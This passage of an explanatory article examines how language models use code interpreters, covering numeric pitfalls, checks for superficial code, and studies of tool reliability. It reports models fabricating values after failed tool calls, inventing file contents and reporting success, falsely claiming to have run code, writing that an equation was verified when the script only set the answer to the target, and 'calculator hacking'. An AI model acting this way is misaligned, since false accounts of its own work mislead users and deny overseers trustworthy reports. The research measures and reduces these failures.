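| Is 9.9 greater than 9.11? | `9.9 > 9.11` | True | No, for version numbers |

In the first case, Python finds a match at the first two letters and continues from the third, so it never considers the match in the middle. To include overlapping matches, the program has to test every starting position:

```python
s = "aaaa"
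print(sum(s.startswith("aa", i) for i in range(len(s))))
```

This prints 3. Which count is right depends on the task. Someone searching a DNA sequence for a pattern would usually want the overlapping matches, while someone replacing text would not.

The letter é can have a length of 1 or 2 in Python because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows two ways of writing it. One uses a single code for é, and the other uses the code for e followed by a code for the accent. The two look the same on screen, but Python counts and compares codes, so a search for one form doesn't find the other, and a count of the é's in "café" can come out as 0. A program can avoid this by first converting the text and the search term to the same form with `unicodedata.normalize`.

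In 2024, Chen and colleagues gave the example of comparing 9.9 and 9.11, which GPT-4o got wrong in words but right when they asked it for code. Code helps there because the numbers are ordinary decimals. But version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, because 11 is greater than 9. Code that compares versions has to treat each part as a separate whole number, and code that compares them as decimals will run without error but put these two in the wrong order.

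Counting positions is another common source of mistakes, because Python numbers them from 0. The earlier program for deleting every third character counted from 1. If it had counted from 0, it would have deleted the first, fourth, seventh and tenth characters of "strawberry" and printed "trwbrr" instead of "stawery".

Testing the program on a very short input often exposes this kind of mistake. Deleting every third character from "abcdef" should leave "abde", but the faulty program prints "bcef". The test helps less when the model has misinterpreted the question, because the model's expected output will be wrong too.

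### Numbers that lose digits

Python stores whole numbers of any length exactly, so it can multiply two 40-digit numbers without losing a digit. It normally stores numbers with a decimal point as floats, which hold 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Up to 2⁵³, every whole number has an exact float. Just above that, floats are two apart, so 2⁵³ + 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,993, becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992 when stored as a float.

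A program can switch to floats without the model intending it. Division with a single slash always gives a float in Python, even if the result is a whole number:

```python
print(18014398509481986 / 2)
print(18014398509481986 // 2)
```

The first line prints 9007199254740992.0, which is off by one. The double slash does whole-number division and gives the correct 9007199254740993. A similar error can occur when a program loads a table with pandas, a data analysis library. If a column of whole numbers has a missing entry, pandas by default converts the entire column to floats, which can change the last digits of long identification numbers.

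Floats also can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. The sum 0.1 + 0.2 prints as 0.30000000000000004, so testing whether it equals 0.3 returns `False`. Such rounding errors can make a search miss a correct answer. In Game 24, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8 / (3 − 8/3). Python evaluates that expression as 23.99999999999999, so a program that looks for exactly 24 rejects it and may report that the puzzle has no solution. One of GPT-4o's successful scripts in the CodeSteer study of Chen and colleagues avoided this by accepting any result within a millionth of 24. Python's `Fraction` type would also work, because it makes no rounding errors.

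Python's rounding can also give results the user doesn't expect. `round(2.5)` gives 2 and `round(3.5)` gives 4, because Python rounds a number exactly halfway between two whole numbers to the even one. This keeps a long series of roundings from drifting upwards, but a user taught to round halves up expects 3 in the first case. `round(2.675, 2)` gives 2.67 instead of 2.68 because the float for 2.675 is slightly less than 2.675. For an invoice, the program should use Python's `decimal` module and state the rounding rule.

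### Programs that only check a guess

Text-like code, which prints or checks an answer the model has already guessed, also runs without error. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found a clear contrast when they gave Code Interpreter to two small OpenAI models and asked them to make 24 from 1, 4, 6 and 12.

GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried the possible orders of the numbers and combinations of operations until one gave 24. GPT-4o-mini, the newer model, guessed an expression and used Python to evaluate it. It tried (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which is 25, and later (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which is 13. Running the code correctly showed that these guesses were wrong, but the code did not search for a better one. A search would have found 12 × (6 − 4) × 1.

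Such a search covers only 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions, because four numbers can appear in 24 orders, with 64 choices of three operations and five ways to place the brackets. A computer can test them all in well under a second.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini both wrote code for most of the puzzles, but GPT-3.5 solved more. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini relied too much on its own reasoning and used code only to support it. As in the CodeSteer study, simply telling the models to use code often produced text-like code. On Game 24, they did no better with that instruction than when they answered in words, and sometimes did worse.

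These models are old, and current ones write much better code, but training can still produce the same habit. In 2026, for example, Li and colleagues rewarded a model for using code early and saw it write empty programs.

### Detecting text-like code with fixed rules

Chen and colleagues call CodeSteer's fixed script for exposing text-like code the Symbolic Checker. It examines a program without running it.

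1. Python's own parser turns the program into a tree of its parts.

2. The checker looks through the tree for signs of a search, such as `for` and `while` loops or the library `itertools`, which generates combinations.

3. It also looks for arithmetic, adding 0.25 to a complexity score for each operation, and for functions that build or evaluate expressions from text.

4. If the total score is below 2.0, the checker warns that the program may be too simple to solve the task by computation.

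5. The adviser model receives this summary but is free to ignore the warning.

Without the check, CodeSteer's average score on SymBench fell from 86.4 to 77.3, and on the nine tasks that were not in the training data it fell from 81.3 to 68.6.

Complexity is only a crude sign of real computation. The program that counts the r's in "strawberry" looks suspicious because it has no loop or arithmetic, yet it is the best program for the job. The program that deletes every third character has a loop, but in a compact form that the test for `for` and `while` statements misses. It is just as easy to write a program that looks complex but only runs a pointless loop, does a few sums and prints a guess. These weaknesses matter less in SymBench than in everyday counting, because most of its puzzles need a fairly long program.

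A more direct test is to change the input and run the program again. If "strawberry" is changed to "cherry", a program that counts the r's prints 2, while `print(3)` still prints 3. This test only works if the software can identify which part of the program is the input, and a program can pass it while following the wrong rule.

### Searches that run out of time

Real searches have the opposite problem, because the number of possibilities can grow very fast. A version of Game 24 with n numbers has

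n! × 4^(n−1) × C

possible expressions, where C is the number of ways to place the brackets. For six numbers C is 42 and the total is about 31 million. For eight it is 429, and the total is about 283 billion. A program that tests a million expressions per second needs 31 seconds for six numbers and more than three days for eight. Both studies by Chen and colleagues stopped programs after 30 seconds, so even the search with six numbers could fail in the worst case.

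When a program runs out of time, the model can read the error and try a faster method, as the R1-Code-Interpreter model did on Blocksworld. But a program can also finish in time because it searched only some of the possibilities, and then no error shows that its answer may be wrong. For example, a script for Game 24 might always work from left to right, combining the first two numbers, then adding the third and then the fourth. It can't express 8 / (3 − 8/3), so for 3, 3, 8 and 8 it wrongly outputs that the puzzle has no solution, when it has only ruled out the expressions it tried.

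The same applies to a search for the best solution. If the program stops early, it returns the best solution it found, and a better one may exist.

### When a finite check isn't a proof

A program can test only a finite number of cases, but many mathematical statements cover infinitely many. For example, n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A program that tested those 40 cases would find no exception, but for n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

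*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studies models that rely on such checks. It uses the term "tool-induced myopia" when access to a tool makes a model narrow its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The term applies only if the model calls the tool correctly and the code runs without error. It doesn't cover using code for an exact calculation within a complete argument.

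In one of their examples, the task is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out a few cases by hand, then wrote a program to try every pairing up to some limit. The program found three sets, one starting at 1, one at 2 and one at 6. In the last set, 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as its answer.

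The answer is right, and one more step would have proved it. If the smallest number is n, the two products on the left add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the product on the right is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). A solution therefore requires

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20,

which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0. So n can't be greater than 6, and a program that tries the six values from 1 to 6 completes the proof.

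In another example, a chess piece starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board and can move to any neighbouring square outside its current column. The task is to find the most squares it can visit without repeating one. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 43 and mentioned that a computer search could find such a route, but it gave no valid reason why 44 was impossible. Finding a route of 43 squares with a program wouldn't prove that either. The limit is 43 because every move changes the column by one, so the piece alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have only 21 squares, so the piece can visit at most 22 in the odd columns.

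### How often does code replace reasoning?

To measure this, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected competition problems from four sources and had GPT-5 judge whether Python was useful for each one and whether it was sufficient alone. They kept the 1,679 problems where it was useful but not sufficient, and called the set PYMATH. Two of the researchers checked a sample and both agreed with 76% of GPT-5's choices for this category, so the set probably includes some problems that a program could solve alone.

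They tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without a code interpreter, and compared four things:

- the share of correct final answers
- which of a model's two solutions GPT-5 preferred, after grading both for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation
- the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution left out
- the score from a process reward model, which is trained to judge whether each step is correct

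They used only solutions with a correct final answer for the last three. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct, text only | Correct, with code | Steps missing, text only | Steps missing, with code | Text-only solution preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
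| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 52.4 |

With code, the models gave more correct answers but left out slightly more of the reasoning. They made fewer calculation errors but more errors in logic, assumptions and strategy. The average score from the process reward model fell from 76.7 to 71.1, but that score is hard to trust because GPT-4.1 mini scored far above GPT-5.

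The average differences are small, and their direction varies by model. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that solutions without code won up to 41.5% more often. That figure comes from GPT-4.1 mini, whose solutions without code won 58.6% to 41.4%. GPT-5 clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with code and was almost evenly divided on o4-mini's. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini were also the two models whose accuracy improved most.

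Some of the rise in missing steps may also come from which solutions were scored. o4-mini solved many problems with code that it couldn't solve without code. Those problems are probably harder and have longer reference solutions, with more steps to leave out. If the researchers scored each version on all its own correct answers, they were partly comparing different problems. A missing step also isn't always a flaw, because a solution may reach the answer by another valid route.

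Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that reasoning tended to be worse in solutions with more tool calls. They take this as a sign that heavier use of code weakens reasoning. But a model also makes more calls on hard problems, and the difficulty itself may make its reasoning worse.

The most direct evidence comes from reading the solutions. The researchers took the ten solutions from each of seven models that their measures flagged as most suspicious, all with correct answers, and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). This confirms that the problem is real but doesn't show how common it is, because the researchers deliberately chose suspicious solutions. All seven models also date from 2025 or earlier.

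### Training a model to use code as support

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In the simpler one, they added a sentence to each problem, telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

The other was direct preference optimization, the method also used to train CodeSteer's adviser. The better solution in each training pair came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. GPT-4.1 also produced the worse one, by rewriting a passage that followed a piece of code so that it relied on the output and skipped some of the reasoning. Both solutions had the same correct answer, so the model could learn only from the difference in reasoning.

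| GPT-4.1 with code | Correct (%) | Steps missing (%) | Preferred over ordinary version (%) | Process reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| Added sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

With the added sentence, GPT-5 judged the solutions slightly more convincing, but accuracy fell by about two points, which was most of the gain from using code. Preference training worked better. It reduced missing steps by 3.3 points without lowering accuracy, which rose by 0.6 points, or only six problems in 1,000.

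However, both remedies lowered the score for individual steps. The model may have learned to write out more reasoning without making each step more reliable. It may also have learned, in part, to avoid the style of the worse solutions in the training pairs, which used phrases such as "the computation suggests".

### When the number is all that matters

Code is still worth using when the user wants only a number. Someone who asks for 48,317 × 72,094 or the number of r's in a document doesn't need a derivation, and competitions such as AIME mark only the final answer. On PYMATH, models with code answered correctly 5.5 percentage points more often on average, which matters more to such a user than a few missing steps.

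A complete search is also a valid proof when there are finitely many cases. To count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both, a program can test all 999, and its answer of 400 is certain if the program is correct. Likewise, if a program uses exact fractions to try all 7,680 expressions for a Game 24 puzzle and none gives 24, the puzzle has no solution.

The objection applies when the answer depends on cases the program didn't try, or when the user asked for the reasoning, as a student or a mathematician might. For the six consecutive integers, a user could ask why no larger set works. A good answer would give the inequality that limits n to 6, which a longer search wouldn't produce.

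## Do models report what the interpreter returned?

When the interpreter works and the calculation is simple, models nearly always report the right number. They are much less reliable when something goes wrong. A model may accept a wrong output, ignore a right one, invent a value after a failed call, or claim to have run code it never ran. Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. For example, a model that relies more on the interpreter will ignore fewer correct outputs but accept more wrong ones.

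### Accepting a wrong output

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a code interpreter that returned wrong numbers. Each of their 300 problems was a single operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The model's program ran normally, but before the model saw the output, the researchers' software changed every number o in it to

o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100.

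In the main test, p was between 1 and 100. The sign s was −1 for half of the problems, which flipped the sign of their results. With p = 20, a result of 50 could come back as 60, 41.667, −60 or −41.667. Each problem kept the same factor, so rerunning the program gave the same wrong number.

The adoption rate is the share of attempts in which the model gave a corrupted number as its answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only problems the model could solve alone, meaning it was right in at least two of three attempts without the interpreter. The table gives both rates as percentages for eight of the models.

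| Model | Correct without interpreter | Adoption rate | Override rate | Adoption rate, larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 40.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 46.3 |
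| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 54.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 24.5 |

The four OpenAI models solved most of the problems alone, but they gave a corrupted number on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they could solve. When the errors were larger, making results between 2 and 101 times too big or too small, the average rate of giving the corrupted number fell only to 24.5%.

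Some of these errors were easy to spot. On problems they could solve alone, models adopted roughly half of the corrupted outputs that kept the right sign. The average override rate was 33.5%, so they must also have adopted about one in six of those with the wrong sign. They could have exposed the fault by printing a known number, since even `print(1)` would not have returned 1.

Some models detected a problem. When Qwen3-30B adopted a corrupted output in thinking mode, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% of the time and the correct value 73% of the time, but none of those final answers included a warning to the user. Across all 14 models, only 1.6% of the answers that repeated a corrupted number included a warning.

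In one comparison, six models adopted 40.2% of corrupted outputs from the interpreter but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The prompt may explain part of this gap, because it told models with the interpreter to use it. Yang and colleagues also note that the two conditions differed in more than presentation. They did not test the strongest models of 2026 with the faulty interpreter, but they did test GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and two others with altered web search results, and each adopted about half of the false answers.

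A faulty tool can be worse than no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B grade-school word problems and a calculator. The model scored 83% when the calculator worked, 52% when calls returned no useful information, and 14% when they returned misleading results. This was a small pilot for a study of search tools. In the search tests, the same model recovered most of the loss when only the early results were misleading. Much of the harm therefore came from the tool continuing to return misleading results.

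### How often is a real interpreter wrong?

A working interpreter almost never miscalculates. Even the flaw found in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994 affected only about one in nine billion random divisions. None of these studies measured how often interpreters fail, but Yang and colleagues' results give an upper limit for simple problems. Six models averaged 99.8% accuracy when the interpreter's outputs were unaltered, so all sources of error together, including faulty scripts and miscopied results, affected about 0.2% of answers.

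A wrong output usually comes from a mistake in the model's script, such as a miscopied string or a misread question. These mistakes are more common on harder problems, which need longer scripts and are easier to misread.

How far a model should trust an output therefore depends on the problem. Suppose that the model's own answer is right with probability a and the output with probability c, that these are independent, and that two wrong answers never match. If the answer and the output disagree, the output is right with probability

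c(1 − a) / (1 − ac).

GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the single operations on its own. If the interpreter's output is correct 99.8% of the time, it is right in 97% of the cases where it disagrees with the model's own answer, so the model should normally accept it. The corruption test therefore measures how a model behaves in a situation it would rarely meet with a real interpreter, although the model should still doubt an output with the wrong sign.

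On a harder problem, the model's own answer might be right 60% of the time (a) and the script's output 70% of the time (c). When the two disagree, the output is then right in 48% of cases, the model's own answer is right in 31%, and both are wrong in the rest. Real errors are less independent than this calculation assumes. A model that misreads a question will probably make the same mistake in its script, and comparing the two answers won't reveal the error because they agree.

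### Ignoring a right output

In other cases, the model has the right answer from the interpreter and gives a different one. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, call this "Tool Ignored". In their example, the task is to find the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is

u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81,

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's program returned 17, but the model had reasoned its way to 18 and answered 18.

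Xu and colleagues studied open-weight models that other researchers had trained to use Python on mathematics problems. They had a language model read more than 32,000 solutions and mark where the reasoning and the program's output contradicted each other. Among solutions with a wrong final answer, 40% to 60% contained such a contradiction. In more than half of those, the model followed its own reasoning instead of the program's output.

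To count ignored outputs, the judge was given each wrong solution, the correct answer and a reference solution, and asked whether the program's output had been right. It had been right in at least 15% of the wrong solutions for every combination of four models and four sets of problems. For a model that gets 45% of problems wrong, 15% of the wrong solutions is nearly 7% of all problems. The count may be too high, because the judge may sometimes have counted a correct intermediate step as a correct answer.

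GPT-5 did the same in the example from R1-Code-Interpreter. These results are consistent with the high adoption rates in the corruption test, where the model needed one operation and had instructions to use the interpreter. In competition problems, the model's own long argument often points to another answer.

### Helping a model decide what to trust

Xu and colleagues propose a correction that they call Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, which requires no further training.

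1. When the model calls the interpreter, the software pauses generation and extracts the code.

2. For each of the n tokens in the code, it takes the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate for that position, pᵢ. The confidence score is the geometric mean of these values: C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

3. If C is at least 0.96, the software adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that says it should believe the result.

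4. If C is lower, it adds a sentence that tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning.

A model may write code less confidently when the reasoning before it is weak. This is supported by a separate model that scored the reasoning, which tended to give higher scores when the first model wrote its code more confidently.

The correction raised each of eight models' average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. The gains were uneven across benchmarks. SimpleTIR-7B rose from 30.1% to 46.7% on Minerva Math but by only 1.1 to 3.3 points on each of the other four.

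Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers set the threshold so low that the model accepted every result. Nobody had corrupted these outputs, so the drop is further evidence that faulty scripts often produce wrong results on hard problems.

The score can also hide a doubtful token in a long program. A program of 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.5, scores 0.957, just below the threshold. A program of 100 tokens, 99 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.5, scores 0.983, so the software would prompt the model to accept the result. The doubtful token can still ruin the longer program, for instance if it determines where a loop ends. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold.

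For wrong outputs, Yang and colleagues tried adding instructions to the prompt. The table gives averages for six models in per cent.

| Instruction | Accuracy with correct outputs | Adoption of corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 40.2 |
| Compare the output with what you know | 100.0 | 31.2 |
| Verify conflicting outputs with more tool calls | 99.9 | 30.4 |
| Report conflicts to the user | 99.9 | 38.6 |

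The instructions to compare and to verify helped, and they did not lower accuracy when the interpreter worked. But models still adopted about three in ten corrupted outputs. Extra interpreter calls were of limited use because the software corrupted every output by the same factor. They should help more against an ordinary bug, since a second program written in a different way may not repeat it.

The models' hidden states contained the information needed to detect the corruption. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on three models' hidden states from just after the first output arrived. The probes distinguished corrupted outputs from correct ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. They then shifted the hidden states towards the pattern typical of corrupted outputs, to make the models less likely to trust the interpreter. With a mild shift, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong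 numbers and answered more problems correctly. The other two models also adopted fewer wrong numbers but had no similar gain in accuracy, because they often replaced one wrong answer with another. A strong shift lowered all three models' accuracy even when the interpreter worked.

Further training, tested only on web search, did little to stop models from adopting false results. Direct preference optimization, which trained models to prefer answers that resisted false results, lowered the adoption rate by at most 4.7 points. GRPO, which rewarded correct answers, raised the rate in two of three models.

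### Inventing a value after a failed call

A tool may also return nothing that could answer the question. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,024 questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of a bank account. The model had to call a lookup tool, and every call returned an unusable result, so the honest response was to report the failure.

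The main test prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The researchers analysed 688 questions and excluded another 336 that asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing. The table shows the results for each type of failure, with 86 questions per type.

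| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0 |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0 |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3 |
| Unreadable value, such as "#Zx!!" | OK | 23.3 |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6 |
| Data without the needed field | OK | 14.0 |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1 |
| Result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5 |

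The model was always honest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success without returning a usable value, the share of dishonest answers averaged 18.8% and reached 45.3% in the worst case. These figures may exaggerate the danger, because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model passes on the unusable content as the answer. A user who reads that their balance is "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to be misled, whereas an invented balance of $4,182.30 could do real harm.

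These were lookup tools, but programs can fail in both ways too. A crash produces an error message, as in the cases where the model was honest. A script that computes a result but doesn't print it returns nothing, and the model may then invent an output, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* described. A script can even hide its own failure:

```python
try:
    total = sum(int(line) for line in open("sales.txt"))
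except Exception:
    total = 0
print(total)
```

If the file is missing, this code prints 0, and the model has no sign that anything went wrong. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the interpreter would return an error message that names the missing file.

Sethi and colleagues found that a short addition to the prompt removed most of the dishonesty. It required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer, and listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 97 of the 688 (14.10%) to six (0.87%). When the prompt told the model to verify the result but didn't name a failure state, 6.54% of responses were still dishonest. The researchers conclude that a model needs an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined (software packages for building systems around language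 models) included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

The status line also lets software detect failures. When the model wrote `FAILED`, the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it omitted the line, it fabricated an answer almost half the time. However, every question in the benchmark involved a failed call, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result.

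It would probably be safer for the software that runs the code to report an error to the model when a program printed nothing or its output was cut off for length. Sethi and colleagues suggest this for tools in general but did not test it.

A model can also invent the input to a correct program. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests agents on 200 simple tasks with obstacles such as a broken download tool. In one case, the agent can't download a file, so it invents the contents, saves them and reports success. If the user then asked how often a word occurs in the file, a program would correctly count its occurrences in the invented text.

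### Claiming to have run code

A model may also describe a tool call that never took place. In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce documented this in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no code interpreter in these tests, but it often said that it had run Python. In one conversation, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. In another, it gave a large number and said that a program had generated it and tested that it was prime. The number was not prime, and when the user objected, the model attributed the mistake to a copying error.

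According to OpenAI's system card, the released o3 can run Python in ChatGPT, so its claim to have run code may be true there. Transluce's results are more relevant when a developer offers the model without that tool. A user who sees only the answer can't easily tell whether the model had the tool.

Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They asked it for the result of some code and insisted that it follow the algorithm exactly as written. They report that models sometimes claim to have done such a task when they can't, and that o3-mini's own reasoning contradicted its claim, so a made-up result isn't always an honest mistake.

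### Does reasoning training encourage invented calls?

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that training in reasoning can make models invent tools more often. They wrote questions that can be answered only with a particular tool, such as what the current time is in a small town, and offered the model either no tool or an irrelevant one. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B instead invented a tool or used the wrong one, before and after reinforcement learning on tool use.

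| Training | No tool offered (%) | Irrelevant tool offered (%) | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Tool use without a thinking step | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Tool use with a thinking step | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning, because the two trained versions differed only in whether the model had to reason before it acted. But the version that reasoned first also learned the training task much better, so it may have invented more calls because it had a stronger habit of calling tools. The rate of invented calls also rose when they trained the model on grade-school mathematics without tools, which counts against this explanation.

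Newer models did better when no tool was available. Qwen3-8B invented one on 4.1% of questions with its thinking mode off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four questions in 296. But when an irrelevant tool was available, thinking raised its rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

The rewards used in training offer a simple explanation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and h for an honest admission of failure. If the tool is broken and the model can guess the right answer with probability p, the average reward for guessing is p, so admitting failure is the better choice only if h is greater than p. In most training for correct answers h is 0, which makes guessing better even when the chance of being right is slim.

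OpenAI changed the rewards in this way for GPT-5, according to the model's 2025 system card. It trained the model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, including some with disabled tools or tools that returned error codes, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't finish. On a test with broken browsing tools, GPT-5 in its thinking mode gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, the rates were 17% for GPT-5 and 47% for o3.

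Yin and colleagues concluded that reducing invented calls unavoidably makes a model less useful. In their experiments, prompts barely helped, and direct preference optimization reduced invented calls but substantially lowered performance. The trade-off is probably avoidable, because GPT-5 was both more capable and more honest than o3 in OpenAI's tests. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides the new rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

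### False claims in newer models

False reports of this kind have become less common in ordinary chats but still occur. OpenAI used an automated monitor to check the reasoning of o3 and GPT-5 in conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures cover every kind of deception, some of it minor, not only false claims about tools.

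In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, misrepresents completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. To make the estimate, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write the last response again.

A real tool call can also give a false impression. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists GPT-5.1 Thinking's habit of using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations as deceptive. OpenAI found no such "calculator hacking" in simulated use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

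During OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When someone challenged it, the model found that its script had set the result equal to the known target instead of computing it, and that the integral it claimed to have computed had never produced that value. OpenAI says that such behaviour is rare, but that users should supervise the model's work on long coding tasks.

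The record of tool calls can show whether a program ran. *How do you know an LLM actually used its tools* recommends checking that record, after small experiments in which a Qwen3 model claimed to have used search tools it didn't have. Software could check code use in the same way, by confirming that a call took place and that the number in the answer appears in the output. In the GPT-5.6 case, this check might have found nothing wrong, because the script existed and contained the expected value. Someone would have had to read the script to see that it computed nothing.

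## How reliable is the whole process, and what improves it?

A model with a code interpreter can answer a question by running code or by working in text, so its overall accuracy depends on how often it does each and how well each works. Let c be the share of tasks for which it runs code, s its accuracy on those tasks, and t its accuracy on the tasks it does in text. Then

overall accuracy = c·s + (1 − c)·t.

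An answer by code needs the right input, the right program and a faithful report of the output, so s is itself a product:

s = P(input right) × P(program right) × P(report right),

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps went well.

Suppose a model copies the input correctly 99.5% of the time, writes a correct program 99% of the time and reports the output correctly 99.5% of the time. Then s, its accuracy when it uses code, is about 98%. If it uses code on 90% of tasks and gets 60% of the others right in text, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 94.2%. Out of 1,000 tasks, it gets 58 wrong: 18 of the 900 it does with code and 40 of the 100 it does in text.

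The last column below shows the chance that twenty tasks in a row are all right, if errors are independent.

| Change to the example | Overall accuracy (%) | Twenty tasks all right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 30 |
| Code never fails (s = 100%) | 96.0 | 44 |
| Text accuracy rises to 80% | 96.2 | 46 |
| Model always uses code (c = 100%) | 98.0 | 67 |
| Model always uses code, and s rises to 99% | 99.0 | 82 |

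Always using code helps most here because models are much less accurate when they work in text than when they use code. The gain is (1 − c)(s − t). If accuracy in text were 97%, the gain would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point, and making the code more reliable would matter far more. Passing data by file improves the first factor of s, the self-checking that models learn in training improves the second, and a named failure state improves the third.

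### Where independence fails

The formula is exact when s and t describe the tasks that the model does each way. Average scores over all tasks can replace them only if the model's choice of method is unrelated to how hard a task is. In calculator tests by Wu and colleagues, the averages predict 51% accuracy for Mistral Small 3.1 on GSM-Hard when the model is free to choose, which matches its score. For GPT-OSS-120B on multiplication, they predict 96%, but it scored 100%, so it must have called the calculator on the problems it would otherwise have got wrong.

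The figure of 30% for twenty tasks assumes that errors are independent. If a user asks the same question about twenty files, one misread rule can make every answer wrong. If the twenty answers are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all are right is 94.2%. When errors tend to occur together, the chance is between 30% and 94.2%. The expected number of errors is the same in every case, a little over one in twenty.

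### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues measured how far single-try accuracy overstates consistency. Their test allowed no tools, so its results describe t. The questions form 136 groups, each with one base question and three close variants. The researchers had each model answer every question six times, then used the answers to estimate the chance that sixteen attempts at a group, four per question, would all be right.

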